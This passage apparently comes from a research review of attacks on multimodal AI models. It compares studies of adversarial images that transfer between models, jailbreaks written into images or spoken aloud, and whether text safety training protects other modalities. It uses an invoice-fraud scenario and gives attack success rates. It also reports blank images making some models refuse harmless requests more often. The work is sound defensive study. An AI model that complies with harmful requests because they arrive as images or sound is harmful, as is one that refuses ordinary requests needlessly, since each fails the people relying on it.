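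Li and colleagues can reply that threat models shouldn't wait for victims, especially when products have only recently become able to act on what they see. They can add that the difficulty of computing an attack no longer protects anyone once an altered image exists, because someone with no technical knowledge can copy the file. "Relaxed capability" is also an attempt to describe attackers with less access, which critics of white-box research have asked for.

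The reply about copied files holds only if the image also works against products its maker could not inspect, and image jailbreaks have often failed to do so. Li and colleagues' labels also record what an attacker can reach but omit the resources the attack requires and any easier route that was available. Adding both would answer much of the realism objection while keeping the rest of the framework.

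### What each view leads one to expect

The critics did not write their arguments as forecasts about multimodal models, so the last two columns below are inferences from what they say.

| Disputed point | Li and colleagues | New channels, old problem | Unrealistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks built on one component | They often work on complete models whose other parts are secret | Transfer matters little, because plain hidden instructions need no surrogate | They work in laboratories but seldom on unfamiliar products, and attackers choose cheaper methods |
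| Safety training across modalities | Models that refuse a written request may accept it as an image or sound | Gaps appear wherever training lacked examples, and more training narrows them | No clear prediction, except that attackers will use the easiest format |
| Modality alignment and fusion | Attackers can target these stages, so defenders must watch them | Attacks arrive as untrusted content or through a tampered component | Attacks on these stages are rare outside research |
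| Harm from combined inputs | Inputs that pass separate checks can be harmful together, even in honestly trained models | Checking the combined content for instructions catches most cases | Most examples come from tests built to produce them |
| Deployed products | Attacks through images and sound remain a distinct danger | Hidden instructions work in every format, and limits on what the model can do help against all of them | Real attacks are crude, and ordinary security measures stop many of them |

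## How much an attacker must know about the target

The dishonest supplier controls the photograph of the invoice. What the supplier must know about the assistant is less clear, because the experiments seem to disagree. In a test of more than 40 models, images built to make one model break its rules almost never worked on another. Two years later, researchers with no access to the internals of five commercial models got them to describe the wrong picture about two-thirds of the time.

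"Knowledge of just one modality", the phrase Li and colleagues used in 2025, could describe three different attackers:

- An attacker who *controls one input* may still need to know everything about the model, as in Luo and colleagues' attack.
- An attacker who *knows one component* has, for example, downloaded the public image encoder inside a product but can't inspect the rest. If the developer trained the encoder further, as Qwen did, the attacker holds only a relative of it.
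- An attacker who *works from surrogates* knows nothing about the target's internals and builds the attack on other models.

The attacker's goal also matters. An attacker may want to cause "harmful outputs", as in the example Li and colleagues gave in 2025 of an image built against an encoder, or may only want the model to misread the picture. The evidence for these two goals is very different.

### Attackers who hold part of the model

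Researchers studied attackers with partial knowledge before today's assistants existed. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, argued that most research assumed attackers knew either everything or nothing, although some classifiers reused public components. They attacked classifiers that used a meme's picture and text to decide whether it was hateful, altering only the picture. With full access to the classifier, they flipped 98 per cent of the decisions it had got right. They flipped 45 per cent with only the public component that extracted image features, and 44 per cent with the training data but not the classifier. With only general-purpose vision models, they flipped 12 to 17 per cent, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for random noise.

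An attacker with access to one component therefore did a little under half as well as one with full access, and about three times as well as one with no access. When developers retrained the image component, the attacker no longer had an exact copy and needed the training data to do equally well. However, these classifiers were easy targets because they had only two possible answers and got just 60 to 70 per cent of unaltered memes right.

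Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tried something similar on four small open models that describe pictures. Their attacker has the target's image encoder and does not use the rest of the model. The encoder contains 1.6 to 18 per cent of the parameters, depending on the model. They judged success by using a separate language model to compare descriptions.

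The attack succeeded in 93 to nearly 100 per cent of cases when any wrong description counted as a success. When the attack had to produce the description of another picture, chosen at random, the success rate depended heavily on the model: about 2 per cent for Phi-3.5-Vision, 9 to 25 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, 26 to 30 per cent for FastVLM and 41 to 47 per cent for Granite-Vision. Allowing larger changes to the picture raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL but not for Phi-3.5-Vision.

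An attacker who has the exact encoder can apparently ruin a description almost at will, but has much less control over what replaces it. The success rates alone don't explain why. The altered picture's vectors may never have come close enough to those of the chosen picture, or they may have come close and the connector and language model still produced something else. This lack of control matters to the supplier, who needs the assistant to report a particular false total and gains little if it merely misdescribes the invoice.

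Zini and colleagues argue that an attacker could use such images against any system with the same encoder. That is plausible for attacks that cause wrong descriptions, if the system's developer left the encoder unchanged. But they tested each image only on the model whose encoder they had used, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack works after further training of the encoder or with a different language model.

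### The search for image jailbreaks that transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models, including 18 that the team created and released. The team had good reasons to expect transfer, because text jailbreaks built on open language models had worked on closed ones, and altered images had long transferred between image classifiers. Most of the models joined an encoder to a language model in varying combinations, so the team could check whether sharing a part made transfer more likely.

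For each attack, the researchers used full access to the target model to compute a single image meant to draw harmful answers to many different requests. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the answers were. Every image worked on the model it was built for, and safety training didn't make the images take longer to build. The images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model as the target.

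The team then attacked eight models at once, hoping that an image that worked on all eight would exploit something common to models in general. They tried this with three different groups, and each image worked on every model in its group but on none outside it.

The result for shared encoders bears directly on the 2025 claim. Training usually adjusts these models' connector and language model but not the encoder, so two models with the same encoder presumably turned the altered image into the same vectors, yet the attack worked on only one of them. The attacker also knew more than the encoder, because they had a complete working model built around it. Knowing one component of the target was therefore not enough for this kind of jailbreak.

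Schaeffer and colleagues went on to look for conditions under which transfer does occur, using models that were nearly copies of one another.

| Target, compared with the attacked model | Judge's score on the target |
|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | About 87.5% |
| Same starting point, with extra training data | 40–60%, up from about 15% without the attack |
| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack |
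| Same starting point, but with a first stage that trains only the connector | No transfer |
| A different model, with or without a shared part | Little or no transfer |

These percentages are the judge's scores, so 40 per cent does not mean four attempts in ten succeeded. When the team attacked eight near-identical models together, the resulting image scored close to the maximum on a ninth. The exception was again the model whose training began with the connector alone.

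Attacks partly transfer between near-copies of a model, and a company that gives an open model a little extra training has made a near-copy. An attacker who recognises the original can download it and may not need the company's version. A company that trains its own model, or substantially changes the connector, should be better protected against this particular attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. One is the connector, since changing how its training began was enough to prevent transfer. The other is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. The number of possible 20-token strings has about 100 digits, while the number of possible images at the size they used has nearly two million. With so many options, the search can exploit the peculiarities of eight models at once without finding any weakness they share with a ninth. This explanation fits the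 finding that breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one.

They don't rule out transferable image jailbreaks, and say that other ways of building the images might have given different results. Still, their findings complicate the argument of Jain and colleagues that many attacks succeed because of recurring structural weaknesses. All of the attacked models had the same kind of weakness, but attackers needed a different image to exploit it in nearly every model.

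### Why models that behave alike can resist the same attack

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that changes to a model's input can transfer to other models, while changes to the vectors inside a model usually can't, because the vectors are arranged differently in each model. They prove this for a very simple model.

Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and then computes its answer with a fixed list of weights, $w$:

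$$F(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Now take a second model that uses the same vectors after a rotation, with its weights adjusted to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w$$

Here $Q$ is a matrix that rotates vectors and may also reflect them. The second model's answer is $\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^{T} Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, the same as the first model's for every input. If an attacker changes $x$, both answers change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly.

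Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector $d$ to $\phi(x)$ inside the first model. The answer changes by $w \cdot d$. If the length of $d$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$, the most damaging choice points in the same direction as $w$:

$$d = \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad w \cdot d = \varepsilon\,\|w\|$$

Adding the same $d$ inside the second model changes its answer by $\tilde w \cdot d = w \cdot (Qd)$. Dividing the effect on the second model by the effect on the first gives the transfer ratio:

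$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version $Qw$. A ratio of 1 would mean full transfer, and 0 would mean none.

If nothing made the two models arrange their vectors alike, it is reasonable to treat $Q$ as random. Then $Qw$ is equally likely to point in any direction, and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a randomly chosen vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's $H$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of $R^2$ is $1/H$. When $H$ is large, $R$ is close to normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$. The average size of such a variable, ignoring its sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives

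$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers. For these the formula gives $\sqrt{2/(4096\pi)} \approx 0.012$, so the effect on the second model is on average about 1.2 per cent as large as the effect on the first. Half the time, it works against the attacker. With vectors of only two numbers, the average would be 64 per cent.

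The size of the harm falls as $1/\sqrt{H}$ by Gupta and colleagues' own formula, although they describe the fall as exponential. The chance of a lucky hit does fall exponentially. When $H$ is 4,096, the probability that $R$ is larger than 10 per cent in either direction is below three in a billion.

### What happened in real networks

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of model. They first trained ten image classifiers that were identical except for their random starting points. When they altered the pictures, the attack worked nearly as well on classifiers they hadn't attacked. When they altered the vectors in a later layer, the attack worked on the classifiers they had attacked but mostly failed on the others, no matter how many they attacked together. Alterations in the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks differed little at that layer.

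To jailbreak language models, researchers inserted vectors directly in front of the text instead of words. They tested eight models, in groups with vectors of equal length, and the jailbreaks almost never transferred. The jailbreaks did transfer consistently among 13 variants of a single Llama model, which the researchers made by training it slightly further. The cosine similarity between the variants' vectors was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers.

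In the vision-language experiments, the team computed text jailbreaks on pairs of models and tried them on 14 others, without supplying any image. Success rates ranged from zero to 100 per cent. They tended to be higher when the models shared a language model, but sharing an image encoder made little difference. Knowing a single component, in this case the language model, can therefore help an attacker a good deal, though the attack here is an ordinary text jailbreak.

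They also compared the vectors that different models produce from the same pictures. After the connector, no two models had similar vectors, but in the last layer the vectors were similar again for models built on the same language model. When the team attacked the connector's output vectors, using only the language model to compute the attack, the jailbreak transferred. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that the connector prevents transfer. The supplier couldn't carry out this attack, though, because someone who uploads a photograph cannot set those vectors directly.

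Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that their attacks on language models were unstable from one run to the next. They studied only joined models, although they say most of the largest commercial models are natively multimodal. They cite tests by Rando and colleagues in which image jailbreaks also transferred poorly between versions of Chameleon, a natively trained model. However, some research suggests that models' internal vectors become more alike as models grow. If so, image jailbreaks could transfer better without any improvement in the attacks.

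The proof is also difficult to apply to images, because altering a photograph changes the input and, according to the proof, changes to the input transfer. Gupta and colleagues respond by treating text as the language model's real input and the image as something closer to a brain implant, which acts on the model's internal activity. This is an analogy, not a step in the proof. Image classifiers also take in pixels, and attacks on them do transfer.

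A simpler reading is that two models can respond similarly to ordinary photographs but differently to images unlike any in their training data. An altered image would then transfer when it exploits something the models share. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images apparently didn't exploit anything shared, but another kind of image might.

### Closed models that describe the wrong picture

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used only public models to alter photographs. The altered photographs still looked like the originals to people, but were meant to make models describe a different, randomly chosen picture. In August 2026 the researchers tested 1,000 of them on each of five recent commercial models. The attack succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time on average, with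 rates of 81.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and 55.7 to 61.4 per cent for three versions of GPT-5.6.

The researchers asked each model only for a short description. GPT-4o then scored, from 0 to 1, how similar it was to that model's description of the attacker's chosen picture. A score of 0.5 or more counted as success, which Jia and colleagues take to mean that the two descriptions have the same subject. The average score was 0.54, so a stricter threshold would reduce the success rate, perhaps by a lot. The test also doesn't show that an attacker can control details. A photograph of a dog that a model describes as a boat is a clear success by this standard, but the supplier needs the assistant to see the same invoice with one number changed.

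Even so, the criterion is harder to meet than "any wrong description", and the attacker didn't have the targets' encoders. The average was 75.0 per cent on six slightly older commercial models and 86.3 per cent on six open ones, although two of the open models came from the same family as one of the surrogates. Jia and colleagues tuned some of the attack's settings on the six older commercial models. An attacker copying that procedure would need to query the target, but not to see inside it. Jia and colleagues don't seem to have used the five newer models for tuning, so 66.7 per cent is the better estimate for an unfamiliar product.

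Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. Attack success rates were lower for the GPT-5.6 models than for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 resisted somewhat better than Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted slightly less well than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The choice of attack made far more difference. On the same six older commercial models, two attacks published in 2025 succeeded in only 0.1 and 0.6 per cent of attempts. Someone who tested only those two might have concluded that this kind of attack doesn't transfer either.

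*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the uneven results. It studies attackers who use a public surrogate encoder to build images and never query the target. Such an attack works only if the altered image misleads the target's encoder as well as the surrogate, and the misleading vectors still change the answer after passing through the connector and the language model.

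To see why images fail the first test, they compared which parts of a picture different models rely on. They took the 20 per cent of patches that mattered most to each of two models, then divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random selections would score about 0.11. Two widely used encoders, SigLIP and a large version of CLIP, scored 0.16. The same version of CLIP and the complete model LLaVA scored 0.11, even though LLaVA's own encoder is a CLIP model. An attack that concentrates on the patches most important to a surrogate may therefore miss the ones the target relies on.

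The models agreed more on the parts of a picture that its caption mentions. For LLaVA, the overlap with those parts was 0.22, and hiding them made its descriptions much worse than hiding random patches did. This suggests that models are more alike in how they interpret a picture than in how they process it.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also retested older attacks, including Wang's, which Li and colleagues cite as an example of relaxed capability. Wang's attack caused wrong descriptions 46 per cent of the time on LLaVA but about 31 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. The new attack reached 55, 39 and 41 per cent on these three models. On commercial models, the researchers used several surrogates at once, and the new attack reached 80.0 per cent on GPT-4o, 66.8 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7 on GPT-5.4. Because using several surrogates made the attack stronger, these figures don't show that the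 commercial models are weaker than the open ones. But GPT-5.4 was no more resistant than the much older GPT-4o.

Zini and colleagues' experiment almost isolates the second test, because their attacker had the target's encoder. The target gave wrong descriptions at least 93 per cent of the time. If the studies are comparable, most black-box attacks that fail do so because the image doesn't mislead the target's encoder, and a product that uses an unmodified public encoder loses much of its protection. The comparison is rough, since Zini and colleagues allowed larger changes to the pictures and used a different judge.

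### Misreading a picture and breaking a rule

Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer, while Jia and colleagues found a great deal. The most likely explanation is that the two groups were trying to make models do different things. To make a model misread a picture, the attacker has to change what the encoder passes on. The connector and the language model can then work normally, and more capable ones will describe the wrong picture more clearly. To make a model break its rules, the attacker has to make the language model itself behave abnormally, and the vectors that achieve this seem to differ from model to model.

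This explanation is an inference from several studies, though Gupta and colleagues come close to stating it. They list three ways image attacks that did transfer differed from those of Schaeffer and colleagues. Some images contained meaningful content, such as visible words. Some produced generally toxic text without making the model follow forbidden instructions. Others aimed at one particular result rather than a whole range of requests. Gupta and colleagues say it remains unclear which difference matters most.

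Results from attacks on models that share an encoder also support the explanation. An attacker with the target's own encoder could nearly always make the target describe an image wrongly, and could sometimes make it give a description the attacker had chosen. The jailbreak images had almost no effect on a different model with the same encoder. Attacks succeeded less often when their goal depended more on the language model's behaviour.

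However, the studies differ in other ways that could account for part of the gap. Schaeffer and colleagues needed one image to work for many requests, while Jia and colleagues made a new image for every pair of pictures. The methods were also two years apart, and the poor results of the two 2025 attacks show how much the method matters. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that images built on a single surrogate transferred to other models much better than earlier ones did, so a better method may help image jailbreaks too. Failures on closed models are hard to interpret, because stronger safety training or outside filters may stop an attack even if the image affects the model's internal vectors as intended.

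If the explanation is right, the 2025 version of relaxed capability overstates what an attacker must know in one case and understates it in the other. An attacker who wants a model to misdescribe a picture may not need any component of the target, so keeping the encoder secret offers limited protection. An attacker who wants a computed image to work as a general jailbreak may fail even with the right encoder. The critics who expected laboratory attacks to fail on unfamiliar models were right about the jailbreak images that Schaeffer and colleagues tested but wrong about misdescription. The supplier's fraud falls somewhere between these cases because the model must misread the page in a precise way but doesn't have to break a rule. None of these experiments measured whether an attacker can change one chosen figure on a page.

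To settle the question, researchers would need to build some images that make a model misread what it sees and others that make it break its rules, with equal effort and equal limits on visible change. They would then test both kinds on versions of one model, giving the attacker its exact encoder, a related encoder or only unrelated surrogates. If misreading transferred in all three conditions and rule-breaking in none, the difference in goals would explain the conflicting results. If both transferred more often as the methods improved, the earlier failures would mostly reflect weak attacks.

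## Whether safety training on text carries over to images and sound

The jailbreak images that Schaeffer and colleagues tested took a lot of computing and worked on hardly any model except the ones they were built for. A user who wants forbidden help can try much easier methods, such as photographing the written request or reading it aloud. If a model refuses the typed version but complies with the photographed one, the attacker needs no surrogate and no knowledge of the model. Li and colleagues count this among their cross-modality threats, along with the reverse case, in which text changes how a model reads a picture.

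### The same request in different forms

Researchers test whether safety training carries over by presenting requests that a model should refuse in several modalities. The results are easy to misread because a model may give a safe answer only because it can't make out the picture. *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 prompts that combine an image with text, and a text-only equivalent of each. The small open model MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 7.3 per cent of the image prompts and 2.5 per cent of the text-only ones. But 9.0 per cent of its answers to the image prompts were safe only by accident, compared with 2.3 per cent for text, so the true gap was probably wider. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0 per cent of both.

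*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 972 harmful requests, each put into 24 forms using text, images, video and sound, alone or together. It also asked each model a harmless question about what it saw or heard, and counted the answer to the harmful request only if the model had understood the input. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers to 15.6 per cent of the requests as typed text, 62.3 per cent when the words appeared in an image, and 49.8 per cent when a synthetic voice read them.

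Only VITA-1.5 was less consistent across the 24 forms, and some models were much more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only from 7.3 per cent for inputs in one modality to 11.3 per cent for those that combined sound, vision and text. The newer Gemini 3 Pro started at about the same level but rose to 27.5 per cent, so a newer release isn't always more consistent.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compared ten open models on 472 harmful requests, chosen because models reliably refuse them as text. In one version, the user typed the request. In another, the request was written in an image, and the user asked only for the steps of the activity shown. A third version used the same neutral question with a picture of a harmful scene.

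| Model | Typed request refused (%) | Request written in an image refused (%) | Harmful scene refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
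| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

Putting the words of a request in an image changed the refusal rate by five percentage points or less for seven of the ten models. For the other three, the rate fell by 12 to 18 points. Every model refused less often when the image showed a harmful scene, but replacing words with a scene also changes the request. A user who shows a photograph of a fight and asks for the steps of the activity hasn't clearly asked for anything forbidden, and the model may give a harmless answer.

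*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that most models it tested, including GPT-5, gave stock refusals more often to text-only prompts than to multimodal ones. The same caution applies to this result, because a model can respond safely without a stock refusal.

Safety training now seems to carry over to speech fairly well. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on matched typed and spoken requests in English and Chinese. Models refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, and Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate was 82.5 per cent on English text and 92.1 per cent on clear speech. Known jailbreak techniques reduced refusals more in text than in speech.

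Some earlier models did worse with spoken requests. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 1.0 per cent of typed requests but 6.9 per cent of those in a neutral voice. For Typhoon-audio the figures were 56 and 84 per cent. Whether speech or text produces worse answers can also vary between models. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 gave slightly more toxic answers to speech than to text, while Qwen2 did the reverse.

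Wang, Liu and colleagues report one clear exception, for secrets such as account numbers and the keys that give software access to a service. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9 per cent of tests with text and 77.7 per cent with clear speech. Only the two Gemini models showed this pattern. The three open models leaked secrets slightly less often in speech than in text, but more than 60 per cent of the time in both. Gemini 3 Pro kept another kind of protection in speech, so its leaks are hard to blame on sound itself.

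Most harmful speech in these tests comes from a synthetic voice reading a text prompt. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), which uses such clips, warns that models may in effect transcribe them and rely on what they learned from text. Good results on these clips are little evidence of safety when the danger lies in the sound itself, such as a child's voice asking how to use a power drill. Wang, Liu and colleagues found much larger failures in cases of that kind.

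### The effect of a blank image

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to typed requests that didn't mention an image. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They included the harmless requests to check whether a model that refused more harmful requests was just refusing more of everything.

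To separate these effects, they borrowed two measures from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and larger shares give larger values. A higher $d'$ means refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower $c$ means the model refuses more overall. With text alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1 per cent of the harmful requests and 40.0 per cent of the harmless ones, which gives $d' \approx 1.54$ and $c \approx -0.52$. With a blank image, the shares rose to 96.8 and 74.1 per cent, which gives $d' \approx 1.21$ and $c \approx -1.25$. The image made the model refuse much more readily and made it slightly worse at telling harmful from harmless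 requests.

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making models stricter in ten and looser in seven. A version of LLaVA-1.5 lost the most safety, refusing 61.8 per cent of harmful requests without the image and 29.3 per cent with it. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect in most settings, while text of the same length usually did not. An attacker can therefore weaken some models with a picture that contains nothing for a filter to detect, though the same picture makes other models refuse ordinary users.

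Zhang, Feng and colleagues say their results refute the conclusion of Li, Zhang and colleagues that refusal depends primarily on the text and not the image. The two findings can be reconciled, because refusal can depend mainly on the text and still change by 30 points when an image is added. Li, Zhang and colleagues used requests that models nearly always refuse, so a stricter threshold could raise the refusal rate only slightly. When they replaced a harmful typed request with a harmless one, refusals fell from about 90 per cent to less than 7, a far bigger change than any blank image caused in either study.

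### Why refusals weaken

One explanation is that a language model learns to refuse typed requests, but its later training on pictures includes few examples of refusing, so it treats a harmful request in a picture as another image task.

*Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) compared several training sets and attributed the gap mainly to a skewed mix of examples. Training models on a few harmless instructions, with plain refusals in place of the answers, then improved safety without any malicious examples. The paper concludes that the refusals were "not lost but rather obscured" when vision was added. That may be right, but a model that learns to refuse harmless instructions might simply refuse more of everything, as Qwen3-VL-2B did when given a blank image.

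*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence. On one set of harmful inputs, a model refused 78.0 per cent when the user asked a question about the image but only 9.7 per cent when the user asked it to locate something in the image. Both versions contained an image, so the presence of one can't explain the difference. Further training raised the refusal rates to 92.9 and 96.5 per cent respectively, while refusals of harmless requests of the same kind stayed at or below 5.3 per cent.

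Another explanation is that the image changes the model's internal state just before it produces the first word, because later positions in the sequence attend to the image's vectors. If this change moves the state away from the region that leads to refusal, the model answers.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured how adding an image changes a model's refusals, then intervened inside the model to alter that effect. In MiMo-VL, a blank image lowered refusals of harmful requests from 93.9 to 67.9 per cent. When they stopped later positions from attending to the image, refusals rose to 96.0 per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B instead refuses more often when given an image. For this model, they calculated the average change the image caused in the internal state at the last input position. Adding that change to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100 harmless requests, while a random change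 of the same size lowered them to 39. Subtracting it from requests with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64.

These interventions show that the internal shift causes part of the effect, at least in some models. But the shift is towards refusal in some models and away from it in others. In two of the five models examined, a known internal sign of refusal didn't change, even though the models' refusal behavior did.

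Pan and colleagues also tried a correction, ShiftDC, that uses the difference between a model's internal activity on multimodal and text-only inputs. It lowered MiniCPM-o's rate of harmful answers from 62.3 to 39.5 per cent for requests written in images, but only from 49.8 to 45.4 per cent for spoken requests. Either the shift in internal activity explains little of the gap for speech, or ShiftDC corrects it poorly.

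Training a model to process images may also damage refusals it already had. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) followed Llama 2 Chat 7B through such training. Text-only attacks succeeded more often as the training went on, even though the data were safe, and 96.2 per cent of attacks on the finished model succeeded in multimodal safety tests. Its other language abilities hardly changed. The researchers carried out the training themselves, so this is more than a correlation between finished models. Since text refusals weakened too, the presence of an image during use can't be the whole cause of the failures. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the ten newer models in the table refuse most typed requests, so adding vision need not leave a model this unsafe.

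### Protecting images by training on text

In joined models every input reaches the language model, so Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reasoned that a language model which had stopped producing harmful content in response to text might stop producing it for any input. They used unlearning, which is training meant to remove something a model has learned. It minimised

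$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{keep}}$$

Here $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, and because of the minus sign, training increases that error. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is its error in predicting a refusal, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ measures how far its answers to normal questions have drifted from the original model's. Training used only text and changed only the language model.

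On LLaVA-1.5, unlearning with text alone cut the success rates of two sets of image attacks from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent and from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent. Unlearning with images and text together worked less well and took more than six times as long, but its training set was small and contained only one style of attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on a more varied image-text set reduced the two rates to 7.9 and 6.8 per cent. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than the modality.

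*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on LLaVA-1.5 and two other older models with different fusion designs, and also tested the reverse direction. Unlearning on text lowered the success rate of requests written in images to below 5 per cent on all three models. Unlearning on images gave less even protection against typed requests. A safety classifier still judged 13.9 per cent of LLaVA's answers to them harmful, compared with 2.8 per cent of InstructBLIP's. Limiting the training to the parts of the network that most affected the other modality reduced LLaVA's figure to 1.4 per cent.

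The protection from text weakened when the researchers wrote requests into images in 11 different styles. They report that these images recovered up to 58 to 69 per cent of the behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. They also report an attack success rate of 19.2 per cent, which their improved method reduced to zero. The figures probably differ because they come from two measures, one of which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even gibberish. On either figure, the earlier test overstated the protection.

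Pan and colleagues compared text-only and image-text safety training on MiniCPM-o. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers among inputs the model understood.

| Added safety training | Typed text | Words in an image | Speech | Words in an image, with speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
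| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

Training on text made the model safer for every form of input, but training on the image-text sets helped much more, even for speech, which those sets did not contain. The four sets also differ in content, so this result does not show that safety data must include images. When the team converted one text set and one image-text set into other forms, models trained on the form used in the test did only slightly better than models trained on the original form. Much of the advantage of the image-text sets may therefore come from the content of their examples.

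Li, Zhang and colleagues found a reason why safety training on text helps with images. In each of their ten models, they identified 48 to 130 neurons that drive refusals of harmful text. They replaced each neuron's activity with its average on harmless requests. Refusals of typed harmful requests, with and without images, fell by an average of 43 points, and refusals of images of harmful scenes paired with a neutral question fell by 20. The same search using images found no more than nine such neurons in any model, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new images. In some models, the intervention may have removed standard refusal phrases more than the decision to refuse. Still, the results show that models use some of the same neurons to refuse harmful text and harmful images.

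### Text that changes how a model reads a picture

*Words or Vision* (2025) gave vision-language models text that contradicted an image and found that they tended to follow the text even when it was wrong, an effect it called "blind faith in text". Larger language models were slightly less prone to it, and putting the text before the image made it worse. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a smaller conflict, in which the prompt gave the wrong number of objects in a picture. Models corrected the mistake when there were few objects but went along with it as the number grew.

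Images and text interfere with each other. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) asked models to report only what an image showed or only what its caption said. Accuracy fell for almost all of them when the image and caption conflicted.

"Blind faith" may be the wrong description, though. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) separately degraded the text with noise and the image with blur, and the models' preference shifted as the reliability of each source changed. A simple rule with this property is

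$$\log \frac{P(\text{text's answer})}{P(\text{image's answer})} = e_T - e_V + b$$

where $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the strengths of the evidence from text and vision, and $b$ is a bias towards one modality. Blurring the image lowers $e_V$, so the model follows the text more often even if $b$ is zero. The paper concludes that stronger textual evidence explains most of the apparent faith in text, and that bias can add to it or offset it. Order matters as well. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) shows that swapping the positions of a text and an image or recording can change which one a model follows, so earlier tests with a fixed order may have mistaken a preference for position for a preference for text.

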